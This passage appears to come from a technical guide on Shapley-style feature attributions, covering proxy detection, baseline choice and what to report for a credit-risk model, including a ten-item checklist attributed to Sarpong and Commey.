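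Auditors can use conditional values to look for proxies, which are features that carry information about a protected attribute. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* gives the example of a mortality model trained without body mass index. Body mass index still gets a conditional value because it is correlated with inputs such as waist circumference. A nonzero value for a protected attribute is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove discrimination. In a lending model, for example, any attribute correlated with the risk of default will have one. Simple correlations between the protected attribute and the model's inputs can also reveal proxies, and they are much easier to compute.

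**Why this case and not that one?** The accepted applicant in the third row also has log-odds of −2, the same as the average, but uses nearly as much of their card limit as the applicant being explained, so the debt ratio accounts for almost the whole difference. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a baseline that matches the applicant on everything they cannot change, such as age. Those features then get zero, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. If no single comparison stands out, the analyst can average over a group, as in the earlier comparison with accepted loan applications.

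**What should the applicant do?** None of the first three rows answers this. If paying off a card also reduces the debt ratio, the benefit is larger than 0.8. The last row assumes that this effect accounts for the entire correlation, in which case bringing card use down to the average lowers the log-odds by 2.48. If the effect accounts for only part of the correlation, the benefit is between 0.8 and 2.48. Calculating the effect of a proposed change directly is better than reading it off an attribution.

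### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. For an explanation that depends on how the analyst filled in absent features, the most important items, with a few additions, are:

- the model and the exact output, since attributions for log-odds and for probabilities differ
- the list of features and how the analyst grouped them, including any columns that the model does not use
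- the baseline, or the source and number of the background rows
- the imputation and its details: whole rows or separate draws for marginal values, the estimator and its accuracy for conditional values, the assumed graph for causal values, and the region for methods that stay near the data
- how the scores count interactions
- which axioms hold, and whether they concern the model or only the game
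- the number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty of the scores
- whether the attributions change when someone randomizes the model's parameters, and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability
- known problems in this setting, such as strong correlations

Sarpong and Commey fill in their checklist for a 14-feature credit-risk model, which they explain using TreeSHAP and 1,000 background rows. Under known problems, they write that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, and that marginal values underattribute their joint effect. The correlation is useful to know, but the claim of underattribution needs a standard of comparison. In the credit example above, marginal and conditional values both give the two correlated features a total of 2. The checklist would be more informative if it included how many of the altered rows contain a combination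 of income and debt-to-income ratio that no real applicant has, and whether the scores change when the analyst leaves those rows out.
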